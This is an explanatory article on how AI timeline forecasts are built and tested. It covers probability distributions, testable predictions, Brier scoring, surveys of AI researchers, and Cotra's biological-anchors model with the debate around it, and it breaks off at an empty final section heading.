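# Errors in AI timeline forecasts and the case for testable near-term predictions

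## What a timeline forecast claims and how it can be tested

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the level at which it matches or surpasses people at nearly all work. Researchers, company executives and amateur forecasters publish these estimates, and governments, investors and people choosing careers plan around them. The estimates vary widely. In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares two of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave even odds that all remote work would be automated by 2045. Critics have found mathematical mistakes in some forecasts and say that others cannot be checked until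 the forecast date arrives. Several critics and some of the forecasters have asked for predictions about the next year or two that can be tested by measurement.

A carefully stated timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster defines an event, then divides 100% among the years in which it might happen, leaving a share for "much later, or never". The definition matters as much as the numbers. Survey researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a far harder target than an AI that outperforms a company's best programmer, so two people forecasting these different events can name dates ten years apart without disagreeing.

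### The median, the most likely year and the date in a story

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster writes down the following (invented) distribution.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031 | 8% | 70% |
| 2032–2035 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2035, or never | 15% | 100% |

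The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, yet the forecaster sees a 75% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is late in 2029. The median is typically later than the mode in these forecasts because the event cannot happen before today but could be delayed indefinitely, and this long tail of late dates pulls the median back.

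A real example is the forecast Ord describes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon. The forecast is a probability distribution over when a system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval (which leaves out the earliest and latest tenth of the probability) runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

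The date in a written scenario may be neither the median nor the mode. A story might have two steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking four. An author who picks the likelier outcome at each step writes a story that ends after two years. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In 48% of cases, exactly one step takes four years and the total is five, which is both the most likely total and the median. A commenter under Ord's essay gave the example of a project that may add up to four months when planned step by step but should still be estimated at six, because the longer estimate includes delays that nobody can list in advance.

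Kokotajlo and four co-authors chose the date for *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in April 2025, in a less principled way. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the single year he thought most likely, and because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, changing it would have been annoying. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2031 at the time, but he recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

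People disagree about whether that was a fair choice. One author, replying under Ord's essay, thought the mode was acceptable if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about using it. Another commenter disagreed, expecting the public to conclude in 2028 that the forecasters are always wrong. Ord similarly worries that most people take a named year as a deadline, though academics may hope they take it as a median.

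Newspapers have already mixed up the two numbers. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model whose parameters were all set to their medians. That output is neither the most likely year nor the median. In the two-step story, each step has a median of one year, so setting both to their medians gives two years, but the true median is five. A like-for-like comparison shows that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. The group concedes that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

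### Where the dates come from

Forecasters use four main methods, often in combination.

Survey organisers ask AI researchers for the year by which they think an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for its probability by a fixed year, and then pool the answers. The result shows what researchers in the field believe, but it has no track record because none of the respondents has seen an event of this kind happen.

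In forecasts based on computation, modellers first estimate how much computing it would take to train a system of human-level ability, often using the human brain as a reference point. They then use trends in chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms to project when somebody will be able to afford that much. They can measure these trends but not the amount of computing required. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

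Extrapolation starts instead from something already measured in AI systems, such as the length of the tasks they can complete. The forecaster fits a curve to the data and reads off when it crosses a chosen threshold. This requires the curve to hold beyond the data and the threshold to correspond to the event people care about.

Written scenarios describe a sequence of dated events in enough detail for readers to dispute each step. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true, a trade-off Lifland accepted in his interview with AXRP.

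### What makes a prediction testable

The forecast "AI could transform the economy within a few years" cannot turn out false. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes how pundits use "may" and "could" to claim credit if something happens and escape blame if it does not. Firmer phrases can be almost as vague. When Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people what probability they attached to a "real possibility", most answers fell between about 20% and 80%.

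A testable prediction specifies a measure, a date, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true. One example is "By 31 December an AI system will score at least 80% on this benchmark, as listed on its public leaderboard, with no human help during the test." (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method.) Without the last two conditions, people could argue over a company's unverified claim or over how much help was allowed.

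Even careful criteria can fail. A forecasting survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI then removed the category from its framework, which left the question without an answer, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the results. The same analysis gave a score of 66.3% for a benchmark of computer-use tasks, which Epoch AI later corrected to 72.6%.

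The event being forecast is harder to define than any benchmark score. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A commenter objected that people would argue for years about whether that point had passed. Ord agreed that the terms are vague, but he knew of no crisp definition that would serve his purpose of estimating how long people have to prepare. He replied that a precise target, such as replacing 99% of fully remote jobs, makes the forecast depend on how hard the last 1% are, and some of those jobs may stay with people for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with the danger. His reply is reasonable, and it makes intermediate predictions attractive, because a forecaster can keep a loosely defined event as the target and still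 make precise predictions about what should happen before it.

### Scoring probabilities

A single result can prove a probabilistic forecast wrong only if the forecaster gave 0% or 100%. The forecaster in the table gave a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, so they expected it to come later. If it hasn't arrived by then and they have learned nothing else, they remove the first two rows and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.75. This moves their median from late 2029 to the beginning of 2031. A forecaster can therefore give a later date without retracting the original forecast.

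Weather forecasters have long dealt with this problem. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide to checking forecasts, explains that forecasters verify probabilities in sets because a single one is difficult to verify. One test is reliability, often called calibration. Across all the times a forecaster said 70%, the event should have happened about 70% of the time.

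They also use the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is each stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it does not.

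Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating a probability they did not believe. Squaring the errors achieves this. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q. His paper, written at the US Weather Bureau, includes ten real forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs to 2 and the modern figures would be half as large.) The comparison matters as much as the score because a low score may only mean that the questions were easy.

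Observers can learn very little from scores on a timeline forecast's main event until it is too late to use them. Suppose two people state each January the chance that the event will arrive that year, one always saying 5% and the other always 25%. Each year without the event adds a penalty of 0.0025 for the first and 0.0625 for the second, so the first has the better score for as long as nothing happens. If the event comes in the fifth year, their average penalties become about 0.18 and 0.16, which puts the second ahead. Scores on intermediate predictions arrive sooner, though a dozen benchmark questions that all depend on the same few AI systems provide less information than a dozen independent ones.

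### When a result should change minds

Scores measure how accurate forecasts are. To choose between two views of the future, a reader also needs the views to make different predictions about something that will soon be known.

Suppose that people with short timelines give 60% to an AI reaching a certain benchmark score by December, and people with long timelines give 20%. A reader starts out undecided, with 50% on each view. If the score is reached, the reader weighs each view by the probability it gave to that result:

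(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

If the score is reached, the probability of the short view rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of missing the score is 40% if the short view is right and 80% otherwise, so a miss lowers the short view to 0.20 / 0.60, or 33%. Neither result settles the matter, and people who start with different probabilities can reason correctly from the same result and still disagree. A reader who started at 10% on the short view, for example, would only move to 25% if the score were reached.

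If both views instead give the event a 60% chance, a reader who was 50% confident in each view stays at 50% whether or not it happens. The prediction may be testable, and both camps may earn good Brier scores on it, but the result gives no evidence about which camp is right about the longer run.

Epoch AI points out that people with long timelines may regard benchmarks as a poor guide to HLMI rather than expect slower progress on them, and names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. If two people expect the same scores but disagree about what the scores mean, they need another kind of measurement, perhaps of revenue or of how much work companies hand over to AI. They also need to write down their probabilities beforehand, because afterwards it is easy for either side to remember having expected the result.

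### Three kinds of fault

Critics of timeline forecasts make complaints of quite different sorts, and the remedies differ too.

Errors in mathematics or code are the easiest to establish. For example, a formula may not match its description, or a program may ignore one of its inputs. Anyone with access to the model can show this today, without waiting for 2027 or 2045. Correcting the error may move the forecast by years or hardly at all, and the only way to find out is to run the model again.

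A forecaster can also do every calculation correctly but use a curve that the data cannot support. If a quantity measures 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years, yearly doubling fits those points exactly, and so does the quadratic 1 + x/2 + x²/2, where x is the number of years since the first measurement. The doubling curve reaches 1,000 after about ten years and the quadratic after about 44. The three points don't favour either curve, so the forecaster has to defend the choice on other grounds, such as a known mechanism or a good fit to earlier data that the forecaster didn't use to choose the curve.

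The remaining fault is presenting personal judgements as findings. Nearly every timeline model contains such judgements, for instance about how much faster research will go once AI does part of it, and a forecaster who labels them as judgements has done nothing wrong. But a simulation can make a judgement look like a finding, even though running it ten thousand times only shows what follows from the judgement and adds no evidence that it is correct. Forecasters commit the same fault when they report a claim as established by evidence although no observation could count against it. Better arithmetic can't fix either problem, so a critic can only ask the forecaster to say which numbers are opinions and what result would change them.

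## Expert opinion: collected predictions and surveys

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, when Alan Turing expected machines to pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000. Most gave an opinion without a calculation, so there is no formula to check. Critics can still collect the opinions and test whether specialists agree with one another and give the same answer when the question is reworded.

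### An audit of past predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compiled it from a literature search. Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the 50% year if the forecaster gave one, and the median expert's answer if the entry was a poll, so a poll of many people counted the same as one journalist's remark. If somebody had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted. Some wordings required judgement. For example, "within thirty years", written in 1990, gives 2020 if read as a deadline and 2005, the midpoint, if read as a range. The list also includes Armstrong's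 own 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207. He says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he counted it as a non-expert prediction and no longer stands by it.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common even among experts. They also clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their distribution looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

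Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that expert judgement is best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody forecasting the first human-level AI has had either. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that needs only effort, which managers can often schedule quite well, from work that needs a new idea. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, even though they know exactly what has to be proved, and AI forecasters have no such clear statement of the problem.

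The data don't support the "Maes-Garreau law", a popular explanation for the dates, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Among 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The research group AI Impacts reanalysed the data in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017).

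The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. By 2012, a prediction could have failed only if its date had passed. A forecast made in 1990 for 2050 could not have been among the fifteen failed predictions, so they were bound to lean towards short timelines.

### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public dataset had no column separating the two groups. She explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that the column used for the comparison recorded how each forecaster had reached a date. One of its eight categories was "expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. That category had 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this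 was the mistake.

An AI researcher who built a model counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and two others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions but not others. Grace thought about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and another thirty were dubious for other reasons. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

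| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "everyone else". That band is wider than the original one, and he noted that the data are very sparse. The preference is not strong among AI researchers outside AGI. The wide disagreement reported in the 2012 paper still holds, as does a milder version of the clustering.

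The regrouped figures also suggest that the people who choose to make predictions are unusual. Researchers who set out to build AGI presumably think it can be built fairly soon. AI Impacts found that people who made public statements named earlier dates than demographically similar people who answered surveys. Surveys can differ from one another for the same reason. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave shorter timelines, with less uncertainty, than those at the two more general conferences.

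### Surveying a whole field

A survey avoids part of this problem by inviting everyone who has published at a given venue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023, when it widened the invitation to six publication venues and offered a $50 reward. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those with working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) presented the 2023 results as a preprint, and the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) appeared in October 2025.

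For the main question, about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the researchers asked respondents to consider what would be feasible regardless of adoption, to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that climbs from zero towards 100%, to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. They entered 100 million years for people who answered "never", and they report that the exact figure made no difference.

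The resulting year is the median of an averaged distribution, so it may not match any respondent's own median. For example, if one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which makes 2047 the median.

A fourth survey went out in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

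| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | not reported | 2042 | 2098 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022, the figure before small corrections to code and data. The preprint has 2138 for full automation in 2016.)

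Over six years, the HLMI date came forward by one year. Over the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it came forward by thirteen years. The change in venues does not seem to explain the jump, since the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else. But for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the 50% date came forward by only one year on average.

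Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected HLMI in 45 years. The forecasts in the two latest surveys were 24 and 18 years, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. This does not prove bias, because a forecast of about twenty years will be correct at some point, and the 2016 survey shows that researchers do not always predict that.

### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

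The researchers wrote two versions of every question about dates and gave each respondent one at random. In the fixed-probabilities version, people named the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Both versions ask for points on the same probability curve. If a respondent in 2023 answered the first version with 2030, 2040 and 2070 for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, straight lines between those points would give roughly 20% by 2033, 55% by 2043 and 80% by 2063. The same person should give those answers to the second version. With random assignment and hundreds of people in each group, the two averages should have been close.

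Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away (about 2057) in the fixed-years group. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years, somewhat less than this 17-year gap. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

Nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate, so the researchers give them equal weight. The headline date of 2047 is therefore a compromise, and a survey using only one version would have reported a date seven years earlier or ten years later. The shift toward shorter timelines between surveys is more reliable, since even the group that gave the later date put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two versions combined in 2022. Comparing surveys that use the same mix of questions is safer than relying on the date from either one.

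### Every task, but not every job

The other large discrepancy is between forecasts for HLMI and for the full automation of labour. Respondents were told that an occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and that labour is fully automated when all occupations are fully automatable. As with HLMI, they were asked to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

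Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can do every job that way too. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. Yet in the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. The gap was 69 years in that survey, more than 60 in the two before it, and 56 in the latest one.

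Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say that they do not know the cause. The questions differed in some ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named computer and mathematical work, the category that includes their own jobs. The preprint adds that people may have associated jobs with physical work, or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

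That last misreading is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it themselves when they write that full automation requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question expressly ruled out deployment as a requirement.

Naming the last job to be automated may also have made respondents think about the hardest cases, while "every task" is easy to read as "nearly every task". Those two readings can lead to very different dates. In the 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent expected an even chance of AI being able to do 90% of current human tasks in 25 years, and 99% in 50. If respondents to the AI Impacts surveys left out the hardest tasks, their 2047 date is for something easier than HLMI as defined.

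A looser definition can produce earlier dates. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said such AI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and the definition leaves out physical work and cost.

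The researchers also estimated a date by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it, then projecting that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This slightly favours the earlier date, but the estimates came from the same people, and the projection assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress already made.

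People can quote either 2116 or 2047 from the same survey, depending on whether they want to argue that AI is decades away or the opposite. Anyone summarizing the survey honestly has to give both dates and say that they conflict.

### Narrower tasks with nearer dates

The 2023 survey also included 39 narrower tasks, which come closer to the testable predictions that critics want. Each respondent saw four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. In the aggregate forecast, all but six had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and several reached 50% by 2028. These included building a website with a secure payment system from specifications, without further human help, and downloading an open-source language model and improving its score on a benchmark chosen beforehand.

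These were the six that respondents expected to take longest.

| Task | Wait from 2023 for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 years |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 years |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 years |
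| Routinely prove new theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 years |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years |

Some of these tasks would be fairly easy to judge. A Millennium Prize problem has a fixed statement and mathematicians can check a claimed proof, although they would still have to establish that no human helped. Other tasks on the list of 39 are much vaguer, such as providing telephone banking as well as human operators do "without annoying customers more than humans".

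The definition of "feasible" is a bigger problem. A feasible task is one that at least one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement in less than a year if it chose to. A successful demonstration therefore shows that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps a year earlier. But if a date passes without a demonstration, a defender of the forecast can say that no laboratory chose to try. This makes it much harder to show that respondents were too optimistic than that they were too cautious. A forecast of when the demonstration will happen could be proved wrong in either direction.

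A fair grading would also have to cover every task on the list. If the aggregate is well calibrated, about half the tasks should become feasible before their 50% dates and about half after. Solving one mathematical problem twenty years early would be surprising, but it would be only weak evidence that the other 38 dates are too late.

The repeated surveys already allow one rough check of earlier forecasts. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them, even though they expected HLMI sooner. This suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about the nearer tasks, but the evidence is indirect. The organisers kept old tasks on the list even if they thought AI had already done them, and respondents who see a finished task may assume that the question means something harder.

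### Why ask researchers at all?

The researchers who ran the survey acknowledge that specialists have often forecast badly in their own subjects, and they know of no special forecasting skill among their respondents. The answers vary so much that most of them must be far wrong. The researchers say the framing effects suggest that even the averages are "not an accurate guide". Years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference to the predicted HLMI date, but people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest.

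Who chooses to reply could also bias the surveys. The organisers kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI would not be more likely to reply, and they found no sign of a large bias. But the share replying fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the latest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that supplied the names. This could matter a good deal, since those researchers see new systems first and company leaders expect much faster progress than the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. However, these researchers also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress, so including more of them would not necessarily make the average more accurate.

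Grace and colleagues defend surveying AI researchers on the grounds that people have to make decisions about AI anyway and have only educated guesses to go on. Researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so they are among the people best placed to guess. Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many noisy estimates can be fairly accurate. They want readers to use the surveys alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters.

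The argument from averaging is limited because averaging removes errors that point in different directions but leaves those that everyone shares. In their own data, the two versions of the HLMI question were each averaged over a large group, and the averages still differed by 17 years. More respondents would make each average more precise but would not bring the two closer together.

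## Biological anchors: estimating the date from computing needs

Some forecasters base their dates on computing needs instead of opinion. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in about 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The most influential forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Cotra estimated when a project could first afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning that running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

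She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, then when that much would become affordable, allowing for later improvements in algorithms. She measured computation in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. The largest training runs at the time used about 10²³ FLOPs.

### How much computation?

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation training one would take. She estimated that running a brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a figure that other researchers dispute by orders of magnitude. The computation needed to train a brain depends on what counts as its training, and she worked through several answers, which she called anchors.

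The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs as a child grows up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI systems need much more practice than people, though she calls the factor somewhat arbitrary. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, had trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience.

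The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors start from the size of a brain-like neural network. Cotra assumed that it would perform 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times as many as the brain, and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. She then used this formula:

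Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the size of the model, and Cotra put α at about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. It may be a single word when the task is predicting the next word, and it could be years when the task is learning to run a company. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the range into three.

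The genome anchor uses the same formula with horizons of one to 32 years but only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte in the human genome.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
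| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

Cotra says the weights are her own judgements and that, for example, 25% would also be defensible for the last row. The rows above the medium-horizon anchor add up to 35%, as do the rows below it, so the middle of her distribution falls within that anchor.

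Cotra could check two of the anchors immediately. If the lifetime anchor were right, the AlphaStar run, which cost about $1 million, would have had a fair chance of producing a transformative model, and companies could easily have afforded much larger runs. No such model had appeared. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. If the genome anchor were right, training a roughly mouse-sized model to learn new skills quickly would have cost about $2.25 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build such models, which she counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

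### When could somebody afford it?

The forecast year is the first in which

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ training FLOP required.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that year. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she assumed spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

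Take the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms have doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years since 2020, they are four times as good, so the purchase is worth 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is too little by a factor of about 19 million. Each year spending grows 1.41 times, FLOP per dollar 1.32 times and algorithmic efficiency 1.32 times, or 2.46 times altogether. At that rate it takes 18.6 years to close the gap, which gives 2043. (This leaves out Cotra's caps. The one on spending starts to matter in the early 2040s.)

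If algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2025 and everything else stays the same, the combined growth is a factor of 5.6 a year, the gap closes in 9.7 years, and the date becomes 2034. The original growth rates would produce the same date only if the requirement were 3,000 times smaller, which is the full difference between the medium-horizon and short-horizon anchors.

Across Cotra's full range of requirements, the calculation gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, as reported by Epoch AI. The median is later than the date in the example partly because of the caps and because she assumed no arrival this century if none of the anchors was enough. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying false precision. She also thought the model's probability of arrival by early dates was too high, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and its probability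 by late dates was too low, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

### Can the brain tell us anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a series of imaginary conversations, starting with Moravec in 1988. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the needs of one are a poor guide to the needs of the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when computers would have 20 watts available. Computation seems more relevant than power, but the amount a task needs depends on the method, and Yudkowsky expected researchers to find methods that nobody had yet thought of.

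His historical examples are inventions that people foresaw but couldn't date. Some expected nuclear weapons and many expected heavier-than-air flight, but he says almost nobody dates such inventions correctly until about two years beforehand, and often not even then. The inventions depended on missing knowledge, which doesn't grow along a measurable curve as computing power does. He also predicted that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. Moravec's failed forecast supported his case.

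He also thought Cotra's dates were too late. He named few dates himself, though he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and in a direct reply to Yudkowsky, he argued that the calculation gives a rough latest date for AI by estimating when brute force would be enough if researchers found nothing better. On his reading, it does not assume that AI will arrive by scaling up the methods of 2020. He thought Cotra mostly agreed, which fits her remark about other routes.

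Yudkowsky already answers this in his essay. A character who speaks for Open Philanthropy calls the estimate a soft upper bound, and the characters then discuss whether ignorance could raise the estimated computing requirement as well as lower it. Yudkowsky notes that Moravec and others had anchored on a single brain's worth of computation, while Cotra's proposal supposedly required ten trillion times as much. A later forecaster could raise the figure again. The bound therefore depends on the assumption that enough computation would work at all, to which Cotra gave about 90%. Someone who finds that probability too high has no reason to accept the bound.

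Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He argues that progress since 2020 has come mainly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But Yudkowsky also argued that timelines would be shorter than Cotra's if deep learning succeeded sooner than she expected or if someone found a better method first. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding sooner, which would make Yudkowsky right that Cotra's dates were too late.

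### Checking the inputs

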